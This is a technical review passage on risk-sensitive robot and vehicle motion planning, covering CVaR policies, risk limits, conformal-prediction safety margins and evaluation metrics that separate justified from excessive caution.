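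A policy can also learn to maximise CVaR instead of the average return. In the left-turn simulation from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, a 50-step turn scores 28.4, a crash −50 and waiting 0. Suppose 2 of every 100 turns end in a crash. The average score is 26.8, so turning is better than waiting. The worst 10 turns, two crashes and eight successes, average 12.7, so turning is still better at α = 0.1. But the worst 2 turns are both crashes and average −50, so at α = 0.02 the car should wait.

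With only these outcomes, turning is worthwhile when the probability of a crash is below 0.36 × α. This threshold falls from 36 per cent at α = 1 to 0.7 per cent at α = 0.02. A policy that maximises its average return would have the same 0.7 per cent threshold with a crash penalty of about 3,900. The designers adopted CVaR after a penalty of 1,000 had made their car too timid, yet in this simple case their most cautious setting is equivalent to a penalty nearly four times as large.

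### The 2019 experiment

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* uses one network to estimate the mean and variance of the return for each possible action. It calculates CVaR as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the policy learns to choose actions with a high CVaR. In each training episode, the policy receives a random α as an input, which sets its level of caution. One policy therefore covers every level of caution, and its user can change the level after training.

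The designers then tested the policy in traffic where other vehicles could be up to 15 metres per second faster than in training and appeared more often. The table gives the range of results over six such changes in traffic for each manoeuvre, with 100 trials each. DDPG is the ordinary learning algorithm that the method builds on.

| Setting | Turn: crashed | Turn: completed | Merge: crashed | Merge: completed |
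|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| α = 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–3% | 97–100% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 15–26% | 74–85% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 6–20% | 80–94% | 1–5% | 95–99% |

Risk aversion clearly worked in the left turn. In the merge, the most cautious setting avoided a few crashes but left at least 92 per cent of attempts unfinished, reproducing the freezing that risk aversion was meant to avoid. The paper's main text says that success rates stayed high, which is true of the turn but not of the merge.

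With the same setting, cars had completed every merge in familiar traffic. They completed only 4 per cent when the other vehicles were up to 5 metres per second faster and the other changes in that test were made, so testing only in familiar traffic would have shown no sign of freezing. Trials lasted at most 30 seconds, and some of the stationary cars might have merged given more time.

No single value of α was best everywhere. After transfer to CARLA, the policy with α = 0.2 never crashed in the turn and succeeded in every trial. In the merge, it crashed in 2 per cent of trials and succeeded in 83 per cent, while the policy with α = 0.5 crashed in 4 per cent and succeeded in 89 per cent.

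### An error in the printed formula

The paper's equation 9 multiplies the standard deviation by φ(α)/Φ(α), where φ is the height of the normal curve at a point and Φ is the probability of falling below that point. The standard formula, given in *DiffCVaR*, uses φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α. Equation 9 omits the step of converting the fraction α into the matching point on the curve, Φ⁻¹(α).

| α | Printed coefficient | Standard coefficient |
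|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0 |

The coefficient printed for α is the standard one for Φ(α). With this coefficient, setting α to 0.02 would average the worst 51 per cent of cases instead of the worst 2 per cent, and setting it to 1 would average the worst 84 per cent instead of all of them. The appendix repeats the expression, which makes a simple misprint less likely, but the paper does not show which formula the code used.

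The crash and success counts are valid either way, because they come from driving the simulated car, but the error casts doubt on what the labels mean. If the code matched the paper, fairly mild risk aversion was enough to stop the car from merging.

The formula does not explain why α = 1 crashed in 15 per cent of left turns in familiar traffic when DDPG crashed in none. With the standard coefficient, α = 1 should behave like DDPG, because both maximise the average return.

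### Recent results in crowds

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) combines CVaR with a multiplier. The robot learns to cross a 12-by-12-metre area with 20 simulated pedestrians. Its multiplier responds to the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of recent episodes, whereas the multiplier in GenSafeNav, an earlier policy, responds to the average over all recent episodes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of runs that crashed, then the percentage that ran out of time.

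| Method | Familiar crowd | Crossing flow | Merging flow | Changing speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2.2% / 0% | 21.4% / 1.0% | 13.3% / 1.9% | 24.3% / 0.2% |
| GenSafeNav | 2.7% / 0% | 26.8% / 2.6% | 19.9% / 2.7% | 30.1% / 0.2% |
| ORCA | 31.3% / 4.2% | 29.8% / 53.9% | 42.6% / 24.8% | 51.3% / 0.7% |

The robot hardly ever ran out of time, even in unfamiliar crowds, so attention to the worst cases does not always cause freezing. It crashed in 13 to 24 per cent of the runs in unfamiliar crowds, which is the opposite failure from the 2019 merge. Part of its advantage over GenSafeNav comes from better-shaped error margins around each pedestrian. With the same circular margins as GenSafeNav, the new training raised the success rate by 1.7, 3.3 and 4.7 percentage points in the three unfamiliar crowds. The robot also spent more of its time close to people than GenSafeNav did.

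The limit helps explain the crashes. Li and colleagues set it at 8 units of cost per episode, but a collision adds at most 3 units in any one step. An episode with a collision and few near misses can therefore stay within the limit. The reward still includes a fixed crash penalty of 20 points, so the multiplier adds to a hand-picked penalty without replacing it.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses an even simpler cost of 1 for every step spent too close to an obstacle and 1 for a collision. Under its limit of 10, a collision counts the same as one step spent too close. Designers choose costs like these because near misses are common enough to learn from, but the resulting limit is no longer a limit on crashes.

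### Who sets the limit

In all these studies, the researchers chose the limit themselves rather than deriving it from a crash rate that passengers, pedestrians or a regulator had accepted. A limit is still easier for outsiders to discuss than a penalty, because they can judge whether one crash in a million kilometres is acceptable but not whether a penalty of 4,970 is.

Anyone setting a risk limit needs to know what it covers. Du Toit and Burdick's limit of 1 per cent applied to each time step, so the total risk over 20 steps could approach 20 per cent. Risk also accumulates over a journey when the limit applies to a whole plan. A one-minute trip contains 30 two-second plans, and if each had an independent 1 per cent risk of collision, the robot would have a collision on 26 per cent of trips.

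A limit for road vehicles has to be far stricter. To match the American average of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could have only about a one in 29 million chance of crashing in every two seconds. That requires a margin of 5.4 standard deviations for a single constraint, or 6.2 for each of 100 constraints. These figures assume that errors follow a normal distribution even that far from the centre, so the risk limit is meaningful only if the planner's margins are set from observed errors.

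A limit on risk also doesn't show how much waiting the last reduction in risk is worth, but the multiplier does. In the gap example, a limit of 0.1 per cent led to a penalty of 4,970, and the car lost 0.1 points for each gap it let pass. At the margin, preventing one crash was therefore worth waiting for 49,700 gaps, or about 69 hours if a gap arrives every five seconds. That may seem too long a wait to prevent a scraped bumper, or far too short to prevent an injury to a pedestrian, and either judgement is a reason to change the limit.

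### When no plan meets the limit

A strict limit can leave a planner with no acceptable plan. The simplest response is to brake, which is how the freezing robot problem starts. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, relax the limit instead. At each step, their planner starts with a risk level close to zero and raises it only until some movement becomes acceptable, up to a ceiling set by the user. They also enlarge the safety zone around fast-approaching obstacles, so that the robot turns early and the planner still has room to relax the limit later.

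In the corridor example, simplified here to plain probabilities, the robot can leave at most 1.25 metres of room. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, passing carries a risk of about 0.09 per cent, so a planner with a ceiling of 1 per cent can pass. If the standard deviation is 0.6 metres, the risk is 1.9 per cent and the planner still cannot pass. Wang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such cases remain. Their formal guarantee holds only at the ceiling, so the ceiling is the risk that a user has agreed to.

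The rule raises the risk level only when every option, including standing still, is too risky. If standing still is safe enough, the level stays low, and the robot may wait in front of a gap that it could have used without exceeding its risk ceiling. *DiffCVaR*, a later method from the same group, lets a learned policy choose the risk level and the safety margin according to the situation. A separate calculation then makes the smallest change to the policy's chosen movement that satisfies the resulting constraint. The policy can learn to accept more risk when progress is worth it, but its choice depends on the reward, so the designer must again weigh crashes against delay.

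A planner should estimate the risk of stopping too, because a car that halts halfway across a junction, for example, may be in more danger than one that continues. If stopping, backing out and going on all exceed the risk limit, the planner should choose the least dangerous. A planner that always keeps an escape route open, as in contingency planning, will face this choice less often.

Raising the risk limit cannot make up for a forecast that ignores how people react. If the planner predicts with certainty that the four people side by side in the corridor will keep straight, every path past them has a predicted collision probability of 100 per cent, and any limit below that rules out all of them.

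## How can predicted risk be made to match what happens?

A planner applies its risk limit to the probabilities in its own forecast, so the limit protects people only if those probabilities are right. In the corridor example, the robot can leave at most 1.25 metres of room, and a 1 per cent limit at a single moment requires a margin of 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose the true standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.3 metres, which requires a margin of 0.70 metres. If the forecast overstates it as 0.6, the planner requires 1.40 metres and the robot freezes in front of a gap it could have used. If the true figure is 0.6 and the forecast gives 0.3, the robot may pass with a margin of only 0.70 metres, at a real risk of about 12 per cent.

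### Checking forecasts against what people did

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To check this, an engineer runs it on recorded walks that were not used to build it, draws the margin that should contain each person 95 per cent of the time, and measures how often it does. If the rate is well below 95 per cent, the robot will take more risk than its limit allows, and if it is well above, the robot will leave more room than necessary.

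The engineer should repeat the count at several levels, because a planner with a strict limit depends on how often rare, large errors occur. A normal distribution fitted to people who walk steadily may describe most movements well but badly underestimate how often somebody turns round. Small samples can also mislead, since a perfectly calibrated 95 per cent margin will usually contain anywhere from 91 to 99 of 100 walks.

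A calibrated forecast can still be too vague to use. If a forecaster ignores which way each person is heading and gives everyone the same wide spread of positions, its probabilities may be correct on average, but the robot will freeze.

### Setting the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin directly from recorded errors, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the method in a 2005 book. For a single forecast, it works as follows:

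1. Run the forecaster on *n* recorded walks that it was not trained on, and measure the distance between each predicted position and the actual one.
2. Sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose δ, the acceptable probability that the margin will be too small.
4. Take the error at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Make the robot keep at least this distance from each predicted position, plus room for both bodies.

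With 99 errors and a δ of 5 per cent, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the first 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the margin. This holds for any forecaster, but a bad one will produce a wide margin.

### When the margin becomes infinite

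Suppose a plan covers 10 time steps and the designer divides the 5 per cent equally among them, as with a risk budget. Each step then has a δ of 0.5 per cent, and the formula gives rank ⌈100 × 0.995⌉ = 100. There are only 99 recorded errors, so none is large enough to serve as the margin. The margin is therefore infinite, and the robot cannot move.

The designer needs at least 199 errors for each step to get a finite margin. With exactly 199, the margin equals the largest error, so one person who suddenly turned round could set the margin the robot keeps around everyone. With 1,999, the margin equals the tenth-largest error, which is much more stable.

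This method needs far too much data to meet strict limits for road vehicles. Setting a margin to match the American average of one crash in about 29 million two-second intervals would take about 29 million independent errors, or 16,000 hours of driving at one error every two seconds.

A designer can avoid splitting δ by giving each recorded walk a single score, the largest error at any step of the forecast. With 99 walks, the margin is again the 95th smallest score, and it has a 95 per cent probability of covering all 10 steps at once. The same method works for several people if the score is the largest error for any of them.

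Setting a single margin from the largest error across all steps makes the robot too cautious early on, because forecasts are usually worst at the last step. If the errors grow to 1 metre by then, the robot must keep a margin of about 1 metre at every step, including the first, when the forecast may be accurate to 10 centimetres. A designer can reduce this excess caution by dividing each step's error by the typical error for that step before taking the largest. The margin then grows over the forecast instead of starting at its full width.

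### Guaranteed margins in a working planner

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) put these margins into a planner that replans at every step. The robot carries out only the first step of each plan, so their safety guarantee needs only the one-step-ahead margins to hold throughout the trip. The longer forecasts still affect which plans are acceptable.

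Lindemann and colleagues first simulated three pedestrians, using 2,000 recorded scenes to train the forecaster, 2,000 to set the margins and 500 to test them. They split a failure probability δ of 5 per cent over 20 steps, which made each margin the fifth largest of 2,000 errors. Forecasts made at the start of a scene stayed within all their margins in 498 of the 500 test scenes, or 99.6 per cent. This met the 95 per cent guarantee, but the margins were wider than necessary. They suspect that adding up the risks of the separate steps makes the margins too wide. Replanning during the trip partly made up for this, lowering the average value of the planner's cost function from 414 to 367.1 compared with following the initial plan to the end.

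The second test put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. A planner that had to commit to the whole 30-second trip at the start could not find an acceptable plan. The replanning version drove safely in 99 of 100 test trips, and in the remaining trip it came closer to a pedestrian than the safety distance allowed.

That result depended on several compromises. The trip had 60 steps, but the researchers split the 5 per cent chance of failure over only 30 because data were limited. The guarantee for a full trip is therefore closer to 90 per cent. They also used the smallest of several possible margins for each forecast length, and let the planner breach a margin, with a penalty, when it could find no other plan. These changes kept the car moving, but the formal guarantee does not cover them.

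### The robot's plan changes the errors

Conformal prediction requires future errors to resemble the recorded ones, but a robot's movement can change how people walk, and therefore change the errors. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect how people walk, which they consider roughly true of a cautious car that behaves in a socially acceptable way. But this assumption fails whenever someone makes room for the robot, and it also produces the freezing robot problem.

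Suppose a robot measures its errors in predicting people's movements while it keeps to the wall, where people ignore it. The errors are small, so the planner sets a narrow safety margin and sends the robot through the middle of the corridor. People now sidestep, hesitate or stop, and the forecaster, which has data only on people walking straight, makes much larger errors. If the designer recalibrates with these errors, the margin widens and the robot goes back to the wall, where the margin is wider than it needs to be. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the plan and the margin depend on each other.

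An interaction-aware forecast reduces the problem by predicting some of the reactions to the robot, but it will still have errors, and their size may still depend on what the robot does.

### Margins that adapt during the trip

One reply is to keep adjusting the margin as new errors arrive. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, replace the fixed δ in the rank formula with a working value *a*, and update it after every step:

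*a* ← *a* + γ(δ − *e*).

Here *e* is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast *a* changes. A miss lowers *a*, which widens the margin, and a run of successes slowly narrows it again. The robot cannot check a forecast until the predicted moment arrives, so for each forecast length it uses the most recent forecast whose outcome it has seen.

With δ and γ both at 0.05, a single miss lowers *a* from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and each success then raises it by 0.25 points. If the planner ranks only the last 30 errors, the formula sets the margin to the 31st after one miss. That error doesn't exist, so the margin becomes infinite. It stays infinite for 12 steps, or 0.6 seconds at 20 updates a second. Dixit and colleagues replace an infinite margin with the largest physically possible error, which is finite because acceleration is limited.

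The guarantee needs no assumption about how people behave. Over *T* steps, the average probability that the next position falls within its margin is at least 1 − δ − (*a*₀ + γ)/(*T*γ), where *a*₀ is the starting value of *a*. In the example, this lower bound is 85 per cent after 20 steps and 94 per cent after 200. The guarantee applies only to forecasts one step ahead, although the planner also relies on longer ones.

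The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each setting. At a δ of 2.5 per cent, the drone's closest distance from the frisbee was on average about half that with a Kalman filter, and a fifth of that with the researchers' earlier method. But the planner found acceptable plans in only 83.8 per cent of cases, compared with 97.1 per cent for the Kalman filter. When it had a plan, the drone avoided the frisbee 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the other two methods.

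According to Dixit and colleagues, the planner sometimes found no plan because the margin jumps suddenly when γ is too large. The test shows that adapting the margin can reduce unnecessary distance and still leave a planner stuck more often. Because a frisbee does not react to a drone, the test does not show how well the method handles people's reactions.

### Adjusting the decision instead of the margin

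A wide margin matters only if it affects what the robot does. An error about somebody on the far side of a square should not stop a robot from moving, but an adaptive margin shared by everyone will widen all the same. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore adjust the planner's caution directly. Their planner adds a penalty for being near people, with a weight λ. After each step, the rule amounts to

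λ ← λ + η(2 − *d*),

where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person and η sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows when somebody is closer than 2 metres and shrinks when everybody is further away.

If some setting of λ is safe enough, the rule guarantees an average distance of at least 2 metres, apart from a shortfall that shrinks as the trip gets longer. This guarantee holds however people behave, and even if the forecasts are wrong. Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on one crowded scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of aerial recordings of pedestrians.

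| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collided | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for being near people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Adaptive margins, three settings | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m |
| Adjusted decision, slow (η = 50) | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Adjusted decision, faster, three settings | 16.2–17.4 s | No | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m |
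| Fixed, very cautious | Never | No | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

The robot was clearly quicker with the adjusted decision than with the adaptive margins, which sometimes grew until it had to stand still. Some of the collisions with adaptive margins happened when pedestrians walked into the stationary robot, partly because the test used recorded pedestrians, who cannot react to the robot. The results also come from a single scene with one start and one goal, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of its performance.

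The last column shows a weakness in the guarantee. Every planner kept an average distance of more than 2 metres, including the one that ignored people and hit somebody. The faster settings avoided collisions because they responded in time, which the guarantee about the average does not ensure.

### Recalibrating after each change of plan

Another approach is to repeat the calibration, since each new margin changes people's behaviour, until both the margin and the behaviour settle. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, start with a planner that has no margin, record how others move around it, and set a margin from the prediction errors. They then run the new planner, record again and recalibrate. Each new margin is a weighted average of the old one and the latest estimate, which prevents large swings.

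The tests of conformal margins used simulated vehicles that had to cross each other's paths. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used the margins, and up to 15 per cent of positions were allowed to fall outside them. In the three-vehicle test, all the vehicles used them and the limit was 10 per cent. Success meant arriving within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Two: collided | Two: succeeded | Two: outside margin | Three: collided | Three: succeeded | Three: outside margin |
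|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43% | 57% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% | – |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 90.5% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Recalibrated, forecaster retrained | 1.5% | 97.0% | 4.1% | 0% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

With two vehicles, a margin calibrated only once was far too wide. Almost no positions fell outside it, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, it was far too narrow, and positions fell outside it four times as often as the designers had intended. A designer cannot correct for people's reactions simply by adding a safety factor, because the error can go either way.

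Recalibration brought the misses much closer to the intended rate, and retraining the forecaster in each round gave the best success rates. But the formal guarantee applies only once the margin and the behaviour have stopped changing. They are certain to stop only if a 10-centimetre change in the margin changes the next estimate by less than 10 centimetres. With three vehicles and no retraining, the margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. Each round also requires running the robot among people with a margin that may be wrong.

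*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids that exposure by recalibrating in simulation during the trip. The robot makes a plan, simulates how the people nearby would react to it, measures the forecaster's errors in the simulation, and replans with margins based on those errors. It can repeat this several times before it moves.

In 100 simulated trips among 10 people, the method kept 93 per cent of forecasts within their margins over all five steps, compared with 85 per cent for margins calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot. Average travel times were 11.1 and 11.4 seconds respectively, and success rates were 98 and 99 per cent. The older method already exceeded the intended coverage of 75 per cent, and the improvement had no visible effect on safety.

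Higher coverage sometimes slowed the robot down. When it replanned every quarter of a second, a version of the adaptive method reached 96 per cent coverage, but the robot's trips took 13.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.3 for Huang and colleagues' method. The wide margins made the robot take long detours.

The simulated people in the planner followed the same rule, ORCA, as those in the test, which is probably why one round of simulation was enough. Huang and colleagues expect real people to be harder to match. Their formal guarantee is that the probability of safety is at least 1 − α*NT* for *N* people over *T* steps, where α is the miss rate for one person at one step. They used an α of 5 per cent, 10 people and 5 steps, which gives a lower bound of −1.5 and so guarantees nothing. A 95 per cent guarantee would need an α of 0.1 per cent and much wider margins.

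### Putting a bound on people's reactions

Recalibration offers no protection during the rounds before it settles. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by calculating how much a change in the robot's plan could alter people's movements. They assume that each person's path changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the robot's commands. They add this maximum change in path to the latest calibrated margin to get the next one.

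A larger change in the margin allows a larger change in the plan, so the two have to be solved together. Let *r* be the current margin, *q* the latest calibrated value and κ the most that a person's path can change for each metre of change in the margin. If *q* is smaller than *r* and κ is below 1, the next margin is

(*q* + κ*r*)/(1 + κ).

Suppose the robot starts with a margin of 2 metres, the data support 0.7 metres, and κ is 0.5. The next margin is 1.13 metres, whereas ordinary recalibration would go straight to 0.7. The margin shrinks gradually, and each step has its own guarantee.

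Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a car, and deliberately used a forecasting model that leaves out this reaction. Their method kept at least 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths within the margin while the margin shrank to about 0.78. With ordinary recalibration, the share of paths within the margin fell almost to zero in the early rounds before recovering. Margins calibrated only once, at about 0.54, contained almost none of the paths.

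Those failures are less alarming than they look, because the pedestrian left the predicted path by moving out of the car's way. Random movement alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.11 in each direction by the end of the five-second forecast, so much of the 0.78 seems to come from the pedestrian making room. Conformal prediction usually measures the size of an error but not its direction. If a forecaster ignores cooperation, people who step aside will increase its errors, and the planner will keep further away from them. Calibration can therefore make a robot more likely to freeze among people who make room for it, unless the forecast accounts for this cooperation or the score counts only errors that bring people closer.

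In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. Its margin fell from 8 metres to about 1, and it made better progress than with the alternative methods. All the methods avoided every collision, because the other drones had learned to keep clear. The designers set κ to 0.6, but their proof that the margins settle requires κ to be below one third, so it does not explain why the margins settled here.

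The approach requires a known bound on people's reactions and a starting margin that is already safe. People may not have such a bound. In the slip-road simulation, a tiny change in the merging car's speed can determine whether a driver yields, and no modest value of κ would cover such a large difference.

Planners also face changes they did not cause, such as a new building or a festival crowd. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a generative model to produce training data for changed conditions, then widen the margins to allow for differences between the generated data and reality. They report safe behaviour under several kinds of change, again with ORCA controlling the simulated crowd. Researchers are still working on the basic difficulty that forecast errors change as the crowd and its surroundings change, which is the starting point for *CoCoNav* (2026),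 a conformal planner for crowds.

### What average coverage does not promise

These guarantees apply only while the planner can find an acceptable plan. Lindemann and colleagues and Dixit and colleagues both state this as a condition of their proofs. When Huang and colleagues' planner finds no plan, the robot keeps following an old one, and the guarantee lapses if it does so for longer than the forecast covers. The guarantees can therefore lapse in the packed crowds where a robot is most likely to freeze.

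An average over time can also hide a dangerous period. A robot whose forecasts stay within their margins for 95 per cent of an hour can still be wrong for three minutes in a row, and those may be the three minutes when a train empties onto the platform. In principle, a planner could even meet the target by standing still under an infinite margin for 19 steps and then moving with no margin on the 20th.

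Average coverage can also hide differences between places, just as a cap on average risk can. Suppose a hospital robot spends five sixths of its time in quiet corridors, where its margins hold 99 per cent of the time, and the rest outside the lifts, where they hold 75 per cent of the time. Its overall coverage is 95 per cent. It is too cautious in the corridors and not cautious enough outside the lifts, but a single check of overall coverage would not reveal either fault. The designer could calibrate separately for each place, but would need enough recorded errors from each.

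Even under constant conditions, the 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of errors that the designer might have collected. About one in 40 sets of 99 errors produces a margin that covers less than 90 per cent of future cases, because the recorded people happened to be easy to predict. More data reduces this risk. With 999 errors, coverage will usually be between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent. Binny and Dixit instead choose a stricter rank, so that the data they collect have a 99 per cent chance of producing a wide enough margin.

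No amount of data can make the predicted risk a guarantee about a single encounter. If a child runs out from behind a pillar, the forecast error may be several times the safety margin, and the robot's performance in earlier crowds will not help it stop in time.

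## How can one tell justified caution from excessive caution, in tests and on the road?

A planner with well-calibrated margins can still wait too long, because calibration measures how often its forecasts are right, not whether it should have gone. To judge whether a wait was justified, a tester has to know what the robot lost by waiting. A crash count doesn't include that loss, and a robot that never moves will usually have the lowest count.

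### Scores that reward the wrong robot

In this invented example, three delivery robots each attempt 1,000 trips across a busy station.

| Robot | Crashed | Ran out of time | Arrived without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Timid | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| Bold | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The parked robot has the fewest crashes, but the bold robot has the highest collision-free success, which is the share of trips that reach the goal without any contact. A late parcel and an injured passenger count equally against that score, so the bold robot comes out ahead. A station manager might well prefer the timid robot to both, but could see why only if the test reported crashes and timeouts separately.

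Published results do not always distinguish justified caution from excessive caution. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, Li and Garcke (2026) trained a policy that plans five movements at a time. They compared it with ORCA and an earlier learned policy, CrowdNav++, in a simulated 12-by-12-metre arena with 20 people.

| Method | Reached the goal | Average time | Intrusions into personal space |
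|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 47.0% | 21.3 s | 1.35% |
| CrowdNav++ | 74.5% | 13.4 s | 8.53% |
| Li and Garcke | 84.7% | 10.9 s | 6.81% |

ORCA intruded on people far less than the other methods did, yet it failed in more than half of its trips. The results do not separate those failures into crashes and timeouts, so a reader cannot tell whether ORCA was too cautious or not cautious enough. The paper reports that its own method had the lowest intrusion rate, but this is true only among the learned policies.

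### Measures that reveal timidity

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends that researchers report a set of measures, because a single one can give a distorted picture. It also recommends reporting the thresholds behind each measure, because the choice of threshold can change the result considerably.

A timeout is a trip that the robot fails to finish within a set time limit. Zhu and colleagues allowed three times as long as a straight run to the goal would take, so a robot that took 2.9 times as long still counted as successful. Time to goal shows such delays, but averaging it over completed trips makes a planner that completes only the easy ones look faster than it is.

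Stalled time is the time a robot spends below a set speed, and the freezing rate is that time as a share of the trip. Zhang and colleagues count every time step below a low speed threshold, whereas Zhu and colleagues count only steps at zero speed. A robot creeping forward at a centimetre per second could therefore count as frozen under Zhang's definition but not under Zhu's.

A robot can also waste time without stopping. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with simulated people who reacted to the robot, the ORCA planner ran out of time on 23 per cent of trips but stood still in only 1.3 per cent of time steps. Its average path was 40 metres long, about twice as long as the most direct planner's, so most of the delay came from detours. None of the five planners tested hit anyone, so counting crashes would not have shown any difference between them. Francis and colleagues list a measure that should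 detect such detours, called failure to progress, which counts how often the robot gets no closer to its goal for a given period.

Success weighted by path length, a common score in robot navigation, has the opposite weakness. It multiplies success by the shortest path length divided by the length of the path taken, so a robot that waits ten minutes and then drives straight to its goal gets the maximum score. The iGibson Challenge, a 2021 competition for simulated robots in homes, weighted success by time instead and separately scored how well the robot kept out of people's personal space.

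Averages can hide the worst cases of freezing. If a robot waits 2 seconds on 99 trips and ten minutes on the hundredth, its average wait is about 8 seconds. Francis and colleagues therefore recommend histograms as well as averages. They also include a measure of how long other people take to reach their own goals, which would reveal both a robot that blocks a doorway and one that forces its way through.

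### Gaps that human drivers accept

None of these measures shows whether a particular wait was justified. A robot outside a full lift has a high freezing rate but is right to wait. Testers can judge a wait by comparing the machine with people in the same position. At a road junction, for example, they can record the length of every gap in the traffic and whether the driver took it. The figures below are invented.

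| Length of gap | Human drivers who took it | Automated car took it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 5% | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 40% | 5% |
| 7 seconds | 85% | 30% |
| 9 seconds | 98% | 90% |

Refusing 3-second gaps is ordinary caution. The car's refusal of most 7-second gaps is suspicious, because human drivers take most of them. The tester should compare gaps of the same length, because an overcautious car waits longer and so meets more gaps on each trip. Rain, a blocked view or slow acceleration can also justify a refusal.

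Human drivers are an imperfect standard because some of the gaps they accept are dangerous. The recordings should therefore show how hard the approaching driver had to brake each time someone entered a gap. If a human driver enters a 5-second gap and the approaching car has to brake sharply, the automated car may have been right to refuse that gap.

For robots among pedestrians, Francis and colleagues suggest human demonstrations as an upper baseline. The lower baseline is a very simple planner that heads straight for the goal and stops at obstacles. If a more sophisticated planner reaches the goal no sooner than the simple one and has at least as many collisions, its extra caution has no benefit.

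The right amount of caution also depends on the robot's task. Francis and colleagues describe a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where reaching the doctor matters more than being polite. A pause in a corridor could be excessive for that robot but reasonable for one that collects laundry.

### Comparing whole curves

Most planners have a setting that makes them more or less cautious, such as a risk limit or a penalty weight. A tester who tries each planner at only one setting may learn more about the setting than about the planner. The tester can instead run each planner at many settings and plot how often it arrives on time against how often it crashes. Here is an invented result for two planners.

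| Crash rate | Planner A arrives on time | Planner B arrives on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 85% |
| 1.0% | 70% | 90% |

If the tester had tried only A at a crash rate of 0.5 per cent and B at 1.0 per cent, A would have looked safer and B faster, and neither would have been clearly better. The full curves show that B arrives more often at every crash rate. Planner A's extra waiting is therefore excessive however heavily crashes are weighed, because B can match A's crash rate without it.

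Choosing a setting for B is harder. Lowering the crash rate from 1.0 to 0.5 per cent prevents half a crash in every 100 trips but makes 5 more trips fail to arrive on time, or 10 for each crash prevented. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent prevents a tenth of a crash but makes 25 more trips fail to arrive on time, or 250 for each crash prevented. Whether 250 late parcels are too many depends on how serious the crashes are, and no test can settle that. The merging car in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* showed how steep this trade-off can become. Its most cautious setting avoided some crashes but gave up nearly every merge.

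Short tests measure delays much better than crashes. A tester needs about 700 trips for each planner to distinguish reliably between on-time rates of 85 and 90 per cent, but about 4,700 to distinguish between crash rates of 0.5 and 1.0 per cent. A team with 1,000 trips will therefore detect the delays caution causes more readily than the crashes it prevents, and may make the planner too bold. Francis and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of at least 30 runs for trials with real robots, but 30 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 10 per cent.

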